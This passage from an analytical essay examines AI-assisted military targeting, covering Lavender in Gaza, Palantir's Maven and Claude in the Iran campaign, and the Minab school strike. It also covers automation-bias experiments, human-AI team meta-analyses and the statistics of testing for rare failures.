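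5. An officer approves or rejects each target, and staff pass on the coordinates of the approved ones.

A bad record usually enters at step 2. An analyst may label a building wrongly, or label it correctly years before its use changes. The ranked list then repeats the label, and an officer who checks the target against the same record will find no discrepancy.

Scoring adds another source of error, because someone has to choose the score above which a person or building counts as a target. A lower cut-off produces more targets, but more of them are wrong.

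### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Israeli sister outlet Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation based on accounts from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the Israeli military used a system called Lavender in Gaza, which gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people, and their homes, for possible air strikes.

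The officers said the army relied on Lavender almost completely in the first weeks of the war. The army let officers adopt the lists without checking why the software had picked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". They typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was a man.

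The army approved this wide use after intelligence staff checked a random sample of names and found 90% of them correct, according to the officers' account in Ynetnews. One officer described constant pressure from superiors to provide more targets.

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejected this account in a reply to The Guardian, which had published a parallel report. The IDF said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and commanders to weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians. It also denied any policy of killing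 tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The two accounts contradict each other on whether software predicted who was a militant. Both accounts of the reviews could be partly true, because the IDF described its directives and the officers described what they and their colleagues did. Busy staff may not have followed the directives, and the handful of anonymous officers may not have been typical of the whole army.

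Israel does not dispute that Lavender exists, and a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended its use for collecting and analysing information about alleged Hamas targets (UPI, 2024). Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the evidence points to speed, rather than accuracy, as the main purpose. It adds that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims unless the IDF opens its systems. The figures of 20 seconds and 10% therefore depend on the officers' accounts.

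### What the figures would mean

If the claims hold, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. Spending 20 seconds on each name would take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours, which is roughly five 40-hour weeks for one officer. Spending an hour on each would take 37,000 hours. To finish in four weeks, the army would have needed about 150 trained officers working 60 hours a week, which is a large number but not an impossible one for an army at war.

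The 3,700 is not a count of deaths, because the military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and an attack on a home could also kill a target's family and neighbours. The 10% depends on what the checkers counted as an error.

The reported 20-second check could remove women the software had listed by mistake, but not men. The army could use the earlier sample to estimate how many names on the list were wrong, but could remove only the few wrong names found in the sample itself.

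### When approval becomes sampling

An office whose software outpaces its reviewers is in the same position as the officer with 120 targets in a shift, who could properly check only a sample. A simple formula shows how many wrong targets get through:

wrong targets approved = targets × error rate × (1 − share checked × share of errors a check catches)

Suppose an office has ten reviewers who each work ten hours a day. A proper check takes an hour and catches 80% of errors. The office approves the rest of the list without a proper check. These numbers are invented.

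| | Without software | With software | With more accurate software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets a day | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate before checks | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Share properly checked | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong targets approved a day | 1 | 46 | 23 |

If the software has the same error rate as the analysts did, it multiplies the number of targets by ten but the number of wrong approvals by 46. Even at half that rate, the office approves 23 times as many wrong targets as before. To keep wrong approvals at one in a hundred, the software would need an error rate of about 1.1%. That is less than a quarter of the analysts' rate, and it would have to be that low to make up for the checks that nobody has time to do.

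Sampling can work well if people act on the result. A factory inspector who finds too many faulty parts in a sample rejects the whole batch. According to the officers, the Israeli army found that one name in ten was wrong but approved the list for wide use.

### Maven and the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran. The main American targeting tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in the 2010s to help analysts search video and which Google left in 2018 after its employees objected (Defense One, 2026). The system combines more than 150 data inputs and lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging within one program. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help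 choose the weapons.

Maven also includes Claude, a language model from Anthropic that the military uses on classified networks. Accounts of what Claude did in the campaign differ. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up target lists. According to Futurism, sources told The New York Times that it helps "identify points of interest" for intelligence officers. Part of this disagreement may be over wording, because Claude would still influence a target list if officers built it from points of interest that Claude had picked out.

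American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners had been developing targets in Iran for years, so officers did not have to approve them at that rate. But planners also reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Maven cut much of that work to minutes, according to people familiar with the Pentagon's review who spoke to Bloomberg, whose report is summarised in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

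Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strikes, according to the news aggregator Particle News. No public evidence contradicts this. But we can't judge how effective the approvals were as a check without knowing how long each one took and what the officer could see.

### The school in Minab

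On the first day, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported in October that more than 150 people were killed, including at least 123 children (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and its building had once been inside the base. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school had a website and was active on social media. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes an image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike,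 that shows people in front of the building.

US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to two people briefed on the preliminary findings and cited in a CNN report carried by KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and that later reviews of the building did not update that database either.

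Sources disagree about what the Americans thought the building was. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one person told The Washington Post the Americans had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. Later accounts say the database listed it as an IRGC facility.

The databases contained warnings that some Iranian records were old and needed review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some of the flagged targets anyway, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

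Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the site, officials told Bloomberg. These teams work with commanders to make sure that targets are military, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut them by 90%, according to Michigan Public (2026). Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts.

Most of this comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its findings. Members of Congress say a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April. In July, Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that leaders had not ordered the usual in-depth review by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review. In October, sources told Bloomberg that officials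 intended to hold the report until after the November elections, although it had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing, and there was no sign of the report by late November.

### Did AI play a part?

No public evidence shows that AI selected the school. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified it as a target. That month, sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, and officials told The New York Times that the strike was the result of human error, whatever the investigation found.

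Bloomberg's later investigation drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. It reported that the Pentagon's investigators had found that over-reliance on AI was one of several causes. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence, but it did not do so before this strike. Zee News notes there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

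If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that someone or something had checked the record. This is automation bias, and it can happen even when the software works as its maker intended. The Pentagon has not published the finding, so it remains second-hand. It also does not establish whether Maven put the school on a list, or how long anyone looked at the target before approving it.

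CNN's sources mainly describe commanders going ahead despite warnings, while Bloomberg's describe staff expecting a warning from Maven that never came. Both may have happened, to different people or at different stages, but the two failures call for different remedies.

### More time, more evidence or fewer targets

A minimum review time helps only if the reviewer has something new to look at. The rule would be easy to write into orders, and at ten minutes a name, reviewing Lavender's list would have taken about 6,200 hours instead of 205. But as Semafor points out, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the school was a military target unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. Ten minutes with the old record would probably have led to the same approval.

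A second source would have been more useful in Minab, provided it was independent of the old data. The 2019 note, the recent satellite images and the school's website could each have served as one. Human Rights Watch (2026) says that US forces had already improved their procedures in recent years by using several intelligence sources, consulting teams that advised on the civilian surroundings, and confirming that a target was lawful before approving a strike.

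A daily cap on targets keeps approvals in line with the number of reviewers. If the invented office approves no more than 100 targets a day, it goes back to one wrong approval a day. Commanders would object that a missile launcher left alone one day may fire the next. That justifies exempting launchers, but not buildings that have stood in the same place for years. The harder problem is keeping the exemption narrow when superiors demand more targets, as the Israeli officer said his did.

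Checking targets against public maps takes little effort and helps reviewers decide where to spend their time. Suppose 10 of the office's 50 wrong targets are schools and clinics that appear on public maps. The software flags 8 of them, along with 60 sound targets. Reviewers need 68 hours to check all 68, and catch about 6 of the 8. If they spent those 68 hours on targets chosen at random, they would catch about 3 wrong targets, including on average fewer than one of the schools and clinics.

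An enemy could label an arms depot as a school on a public map, so a match should send the target to a person for review rather than cancel the strike. Public maps also don't show who belongs to Hamas, so checking them would have done little to protect a man whom Lavender listed by mistake.

### Would more automation have caught the error?

After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. Minab is a strong case for such tools because the analyst's note already existed in digital form. Software could have compared the two systems, or listed every record that nobody had updated for years, much faster than people could.

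But if CNN's sources are right, the databases already contained warnings and commanders bypassed them, so they could bypass a new one just as easily. A lock would be harder to ignore. The software could refuse to send a target for approval if its record is more than, say, two years old, until a named analyst has checked a recent image. A commander in a hurry might still need a way to override the lock, but would have to do so for each target and under his own name. If hundreds of records were old, the lock would considerably slow the start of a campaign.

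The benefit of automatic checks also depends on what commanders do with the time saved. Suppose the checks cut the invented office's error rate from 5% to 1%, and its commanders respond by raising its targets from 1,000 a day to 5,000. The ten reviewers can then check only 2% of the targets, and the office approves about 49 wrong ones a day, up from 46.

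## How people come to trust a system too much or too little

Automatic checks help only if people respond to them sensibly. Before the strike on Minab, the staff who reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence trusted it too much for that job. Other people make the opposite mistake and ignore software when it is right.

### What trust rests on

The review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Lee and See describe three grounds for trusting a system. Performance is what the system does, including its past record. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

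The US Army trusted the Patriot's automatic mode because of its record in the 1991 Gulf War. Examining its purpose and process as well would have revealed reasons for doubt, such as its origins in a system designed for the edge of space and its broad criteria for identifying radar-seeking missiles.

Drawing on research on trust between people, Lee and See add that trust is more stable when it has more than one basis. An F-16 pilot who trusts the ground-collision system only because it has never pulled up by mistake may switch it off after one false alarm, while one who knows that an error in the terrain map caused the alarm may distrust the system only over that area.

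Trust that looks calibrated on average can still be wrong in every case. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time by day and 65% at night, and half its images are taken at night. An analyst who always expects 80% accuracy is right on average, but trusts the classifier too little by day and too much at night. Lee and See therefore also want trust to be specific, so that it changes with the situation and differs between a system's functions. The staff who relied on Maven to catch old records may have had good reason to trust it for combining data and planning strikes.

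### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

People over-trust a system when their trust exceeds its capabilities, and under-trust it when their trust falls short of them. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for more than a day until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

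Over-trust often shows up as automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. Suppose a recent photograph shows that a proposed target is now a school. An officer who has the photograph but approves the strike because the software ranked the target highly makes an error of commission. An officer who never looks at the photograph because the software raised no alarm makes an error of omission.

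Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for the opposite tendency, in which people reject a system's advice in favour of their own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the system does better. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) count the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an airliner as a case, because the crew acted against correct output from the Aegis system. That is debatable, since if a hard-to-follow altitude display led the crew to think the airliner was descending, they misread the system rather than distrusted it.

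### How a review can catch errors and still lower accuracy

Suppose an adviser, human or machine, is right 90% of the time in a choice between two answers. Its user follows 95% of its right advice and 70% of its wrong advice. These numbers are invented. In 1,000 cases, the results are:

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 855 right decisions | 45 wrong decisions | 900 |
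| Advice is wrong | 70 wrong decisions | 30 right decisions | 100 |

The user and adviser together are right in 885 of 1,000 cases, or 88.5%. The user catches 30 of the adviser's 100 errors but adds 45 by rejecting correct recommendations, so following every recommendation would have been better, with 900 cases right. An office that counted only the 30 errors caught would think the review was working.

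Review raises accuracy only if:

share of wrong advice rejected ÷ share of right advice rejected > adviser's accuracy ÷ (1 − adviser's accuracy)

If an adviser is right 90% of the time, the user has to be more than nine times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. The user in the table is only six times as likely (30% against 5%). If the adviser improves to 99%, the ratio has to be more than 99. A more accurate system therefore needs a reviewer who is better at telling wrong advice from right, although the reviewer will see fewer errors to learn from.

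Accuracy is the wrong measure if some errors do much more harm than others. The review in the table is worth having if the errors it catches are, on average, more than 1.5 times (45 ÷ 30) as harmful as those it adds. Most commanders would keep a reviewer who stopped 30 attacks on buses but let 45 parked tanks survive until the next day.

### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published an experiment that measured both kinds of automation bias. In *Automation*, her report to NASA, Skitka explains that 80 students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always correct.

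The aid failed to flag six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, each of which contradicted the gauges or the map, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

The students with the aid did better overall, though these results are often cited as a warning against automation. With the aid, students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 without it. They got 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, but 6 fewer right on the 12 it got wrong. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on what the 12 are. It would be a bad one if they were friendly aircraft and the 88 were routine position reports.

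The aid was right on 88 events, so the students added less than one correct response to what it would have achieved alone. The aid flagged 94% of events, but the students' average estimate was about 81%. A survey of their trust would therefore have suggested that they trusted the aid too little, even though they followed most of its wrong instructions. Armed forces that want to know whether their staff over-rely on a system should observe how staff use it as well as ask what they think of it.

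Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the computer gave a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that there were five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, although they later wrote that it would be safer to leave the engine running if such a message were the only sign of fire.

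Experts in other fields can also trust AI too much, according to two experiments summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Radiologists who read mammograms correctly about 80% of the time were right only 20% to 45% of the time when they were given a wrong answer they believed came from an AI. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In the other experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters whose AI the researchers had deliberately made imperfect.

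### Nine countries and a little knowledge

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten rounds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

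People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with somewhat more background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfidence, because people with a little background know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make staff rely on it more than they should.

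The experiment is less conclusive about automation bias than its size suggests. Changing an answer is only a mistake if the first answer was right, and the figures combine good changes with bad ones. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, which is hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. Describing the AI as extensively tested also made little difference, raising the rate of changes by less than two percentage points.

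### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, while the comparison group did so 18.2% of the time.

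The adviser's description also influenced the cadets more than the young people from the general public, who changed their answers about equally often whichever description they were given. The cadets changed theirs in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Their response was sensible given what the researchers had told them, but the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate, because chance determined whether its advice was right. A soldier who relies on such a label outside the laboratory is trusting whoever did the testing.

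Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and the cadets who took part had volunteered. They also did the task three years after the public did, when AI had become much more familiar. The cadets were not under fire, and the experiment did not measure errors of omission, which may matter more when software checks thousands of records and leaves most of them unflagged.

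The study also reports that cadets and the public were equally averse to algorithms, at about 44% and 45%. These figures seem to include rounds in which participants were already right and the AI agreed with them, so participants had no reason to change their answer. Otherwise, if about half the advice was right, 44% of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The experiment therefore shows little about whether officers reject good advice.

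### Are people with AI better than either alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of over 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) does the same for generative AI, which produces text and images, using almost entirely different studies. Both report Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores typically spread by 10 points, a g of −0.35 means an average 3.5 points worse.

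| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually did better work with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in studies from 2022–23. That suggested newer systems might close the gap, but the 2026 result makes this less likely.

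The 2024 analysis found losses mainly in decision-making tasks and larger gains in creating content. It also found that when people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (+0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54; both figures are from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*). The reliance table suggests why. When the adviser is usually right, most disagreements are the user's mistake, so a user who can't tell when the adviser is wrong will usually do harm by overriding it.

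These averages are weak evidence about any particular command post. The experiments varied widely, and the 2026 figure of −0.35 is based on only 171 results, because few studies tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers at each step and call for larger independent audits. Still, adding a human reviewer to an accurate system may not improve accuracy. An organisation can find out by testing the reviewer alone, the system alone and both together on the same cases.

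### Explanations

In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for future experiments, since the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. The gain is also measured against people working alone, so it doesn't show that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. People may just have followed good advice more readily.

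Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) studied trust in a DARPA-funded pilot, reported in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*. In a triage simulation, 263 civilians without medical training chose how to treat casualties and then judged an AI's choices. Some saw an explanation automatically, some had to press a button for it, and some got none.

Trust depended most on whether the AI agreed with the participant. When the two had made the same choice, the odds of a higher trust rating were 87% greater. People who got no explanation tended to trust the AI less, but a difference that large would appear about one time in ten by chance. Explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the AI, so Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations reinforce trust rather than create it.

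The study did not measure whether people made better decisions, and it could hardly have done so, because the DARPA programme deals with dilemmas that have no agreed right answer. But the study's result is worrying for decisions that do have a right answer. If an officer mistakes a school for a barracks and the software makes the same mistake, the agreement will raise the officer's trust just when the recommendation most needs to be challenged, and a fluent explanation may raise it further. An explanation is more useful if it gives the officer something to check, such as the date of the photograph used to make the recommendation.

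### What training can change

Skitka's team also tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs and used an aid that again made six errors of each type.

| Remedy | Wrong instructions obeyed | Events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Teach users about errors of omission and commission | Fell from 3.84 to 2.59 of 6 | No effect |
| Tell users they must verify every instruction | No clear effect | No effect |
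| Show the word "Verify" with each instruction | No effect | No effect |
| Add a second crew member | No effect | No effect |

The most obvious safeguards, ordering people to check and adding a second crew member, did not measurably help, though the second crew member also had to do arithmetic to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. Teaching people how automation misleads them cut the number of wrong instructions they obeyed by about a third, but they still obeyed more than two in six. The teaching did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed, perhaps because it is easier to question an instruction than to keep looking for something unprompted.

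Choosing naturally suspicious operators may not help either. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a test of complacency about automation detected 53% of the automation's failures, while the others detected 19%.

Training should probably let people experience the system's failures for themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Trainees who see only correct advice learn that checking is a waste of time. Instructors can use old cases with known answers, including some that the system got wrong, and give the answer after each one.

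If the system is right 98% of the time, however, 100 ordinary cases will contain only about two errors, which is too few to practise on. An instructor who raises the number of errors to 30 has to tell trainees that the real rate is 2%, or they will trust the system too little. With enough cases, the instructor can fill in a reliance table for each trainee. A trainee who rejects half the wrong advice and only 2% of the right advice from the 90% adviser would raise accuracy to 93.2%.

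### Confidence for each case

Users could better choose which recommendations to follow if they knew which were doubtful. Suppose the 90% adviser gives a confidence score with each of its 1,000 recommendations, and is right in 780 of the 800 high-score cases and 120 of the 200 low-score cases. A user who follows it in the 800, and decides the other 200 from separate evidence with 75% accuracy, gets 780 + 150 = 930 right, more than either the adviser alone or the user who reviewed everything.

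The gain disappears if the user is right in 60% or fewer of the doubtful cases, or if the scores do not reflect how often the adviser is right. The example is arithmetic, not an experiment, but there is some evidence for the idea behind it in the 2026 meta-analysis, where pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An organisation can also have people record their own answer before the software shows its recommendation. This makes them look at the evidence, and the organisation can later count how often people changed a right answer to a wrong one because of the software's advice.

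Participants in the two aircraft experiments gave their own answers before seeing the advice, and the cadets and young civilians followed a fairly small share of the wrong advice. Skitka's students, who did not answer first, obeyed about 65% of the wrong instructions. But the tasks were very different, and Skitka's students were steering at the same time. To measure the effect of answering first, researchers would have to assign some people to answer before seeing the advice and show it to others straight away.

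The method also takes time, and it works only if the person can see the case without the software's help. An analyst can judge a photograph before seeing the classifier's label, but a Patriot operator cannot judge a track until the computer displays it, usually with a classification. Designers could show the track's speed and height a few seconds before its classification, but a crew with one minute to decide may not want to wait.

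### Widening and withdrawing trust

Because trust in one function or setting does not carry over to another, an organisation should extend it in steps. A navy might first let new software advise crews in quiet waters, with the crews still making the decisions, and compare its recommendations with what the objects turned out to be. If the results are good, the navy could try busier waters, and later let the software act alone on the clearest cases. None of the experiments above tests this approach, but it would give crews experience of the system before their lives depend on it.

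The navy should also decide in advance what evidence would make it reduce its use of the software. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a system after seeing it fail, even if it was normally very reliable. One dramatic accident can therefore end the use of a good system, while a slow rise in errors may go unnoticed. If the navy approved the software expecting 2% of its recommendations to be wrong, it could suspend use whenever more than 20 of the last 500 were wrong, which is twice the expected 10.

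Such a rule works only if someone finds out which recommendations were wrong. After an air strike, people may never go back to check what the building was, and an error they don't discover won't change how much they trust the system. Armed forces would have to assign analysts to investigate a random sample of past recommendations, including ones nobody complained about. They would also have to start a new record whenever the supplier changes the software, since the old record describes a system they no longer have.

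## How much testing justifies trust

A navy can find out fairly quickly whether its software is wrong in 2% of cases, because a few hundred checked recommendations will contain several errors. Rarer errors are harder to measure. An automated gun that would shoot down one in every 10,000 friendly helicopters will probably pass every test its owners can afford, so they will discover the fault only after it kills people.

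### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails once in 100 trials has a 37% chance of passing 100 of them, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence that it is any better than that. It has only a 5% chance of passing 300. Statisticians often use 5% as the cut-off. The "95% upper bound" on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record this long would happen only 5% of the time:

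(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials.

A good system can easily miss this standard. One that fails on average once in 3,000 trials has only a 37% chance of passing all 3,000. If it fails once during testing, the testers need about 4,700 trials in total to make the same claim, and they have to leave the fault in. Repairing it creates a new system, so they would have to start counting again.

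The number of trials needed depends on the decision. In the invented warship example, waiting for an officer in wartime would lead to an average of 30 deaths per encounter, so the machine was the better choice as long as it got fewer than 15.5% of cases wrong. About 20 error-free trials would support that. Near a civilian airport in peacetime, the limit falls to 0.53%, which would take about 570 error-free trials to support. By the same arithmetic, the nuclear launch decision would require testing on about 270,000 realistic alarms, even if the national leader's error rate were already known.

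### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

In 2003 the Patriots fired at friendly aircraft on 2 of about 41,000 coalition sorties, or one in 20,000. To show beforehand that the rate would be no higher, the US Army would have needed 60,000 sorties without such a mistake, more than the coalition flew. Many of those aircraft never came near a battery, so the rate per encounter was higher and the Army could have tested for it with fewer trials. But a test result of "less than 1 in 1,000 sorties" would still have allowed for up to 41 such mistakes.

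The problem is much worse for software that has to be as reliable as an airliner's. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

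Developers can repair faults as they find them and predict the final failure rate from the trend, but reaching the target this way could take impractically long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

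A buyer also cannot solve the problem by running two programs from different suppliers and trusting them when they agree. To calculate how reliable the pair is, the buyer would have to assume that the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could confirm this at such low failure rates.

As an exception, they found that about 1.3 years of testing would be enough for a system that handles only one input a day, if testers can run each trial in a tenth of a second. Software that assesses targets or benefit claims may not qualify, because although testers can run it on old cases much faster than new ones arrive, someone has to establish the right answer for every trial. If an analyst needs an hour to find out what a building in a satellite image really was, 3,000 images will take one person about a year and a half.

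Safety engineers have accepted this limit for decades. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at the most demanding safety level, but states elsewhere that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The article also cites Littlewood and Strigini, who reached a similar conclusion in 1993.

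Testing is still useful for military AI, much of which has error rates that testers can easily measure. But it is not enough to support a claim that a grave error will almost never happen.

### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose a classifier passes 3,000 trials, of which 30 took place in fog. Its overall failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but the testers can claim only that its failure rate in fog is below about 1 in 10. If the army then sends it somewhere that is foggy half the time, the tests no longer rule out an overall failure rate of 5%.

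Trials must also be independent. If 3,000 video frames come from 30 flights, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the testers have closer to 30 trials than 3,000. The failure rate must be constant too. The Patriot battery that failed to intercept the missile at Dhahran in 1991 became less accurate the longer its computer ran. Engineers could have run thousands of short tests, restarting the computer before each one, without noticing the problem.

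An enemy makes the problem worse by deliberately looking for failures. If one disguise in 10,000 fools the classifier, testers who try disguises at random will probably miss it. An enemy who finds it will use it on every vehicle, raising the failure rate from 0.01% to nearly 100%. Testers should try to think like the enemy, but failing to find a weakness doesn't give them a number to put into the formula.

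Each software update restarts the count of trials. The team testing the AI-flown X-62A kept revising its software over 21 test flights, so the flights were not 21 trials of the same system. Even if they had been, and all were clean, the rule of three would show only that the failure rate was below one in seven. Frequent updates help improve software but make it hard to build up a test record. If a supplier updates a classifier every two weeks and 3,000 trials take ten weeks, nobody can finish testing a version before the next one replaces it.

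Confidence scores can hide all these problems. Suppose an automated gun refers every case with a low confidence score to an operator. In tests, its classifier makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and gives low scores to 90 of them, so the gun acts on only 10. In smoke, the classifier makes 1,000 errors in the same number of cases and gives low scores to only 200, so the gun acts on 800. Total errors have risen tenfold, but the errors the gun acts on have risen eightyfold. An operator who watches the scores may see nothing unusual, because most of the new errors have high scores. To notice the change, someone has to compare the classifier's answers with the correct ones.

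### Assurance cases

Testing alone can't support a claim about very rare errors, so engineers combine it with other evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They break the main claim into smaller claims and give evidence for each.

The commander has changed the rules of the hypothetical gun that guards a base, so it holds fire when the operator doesn't answer. It now fires without approval only if an aircraft sends no friendly signal and the classifier scores it at 0.9 or higher. The commander wants to claim that the gun will fire without approval on fewer than one in 100,000 friendly aircraft. Testing the whole system would take 300,000 friendly approaches without such an error, or about 41 years at 20 a day.

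The commander can split the claim in two:

chance of a wrong shot = chance that the transponder is silent × chance of a high score when it is silent

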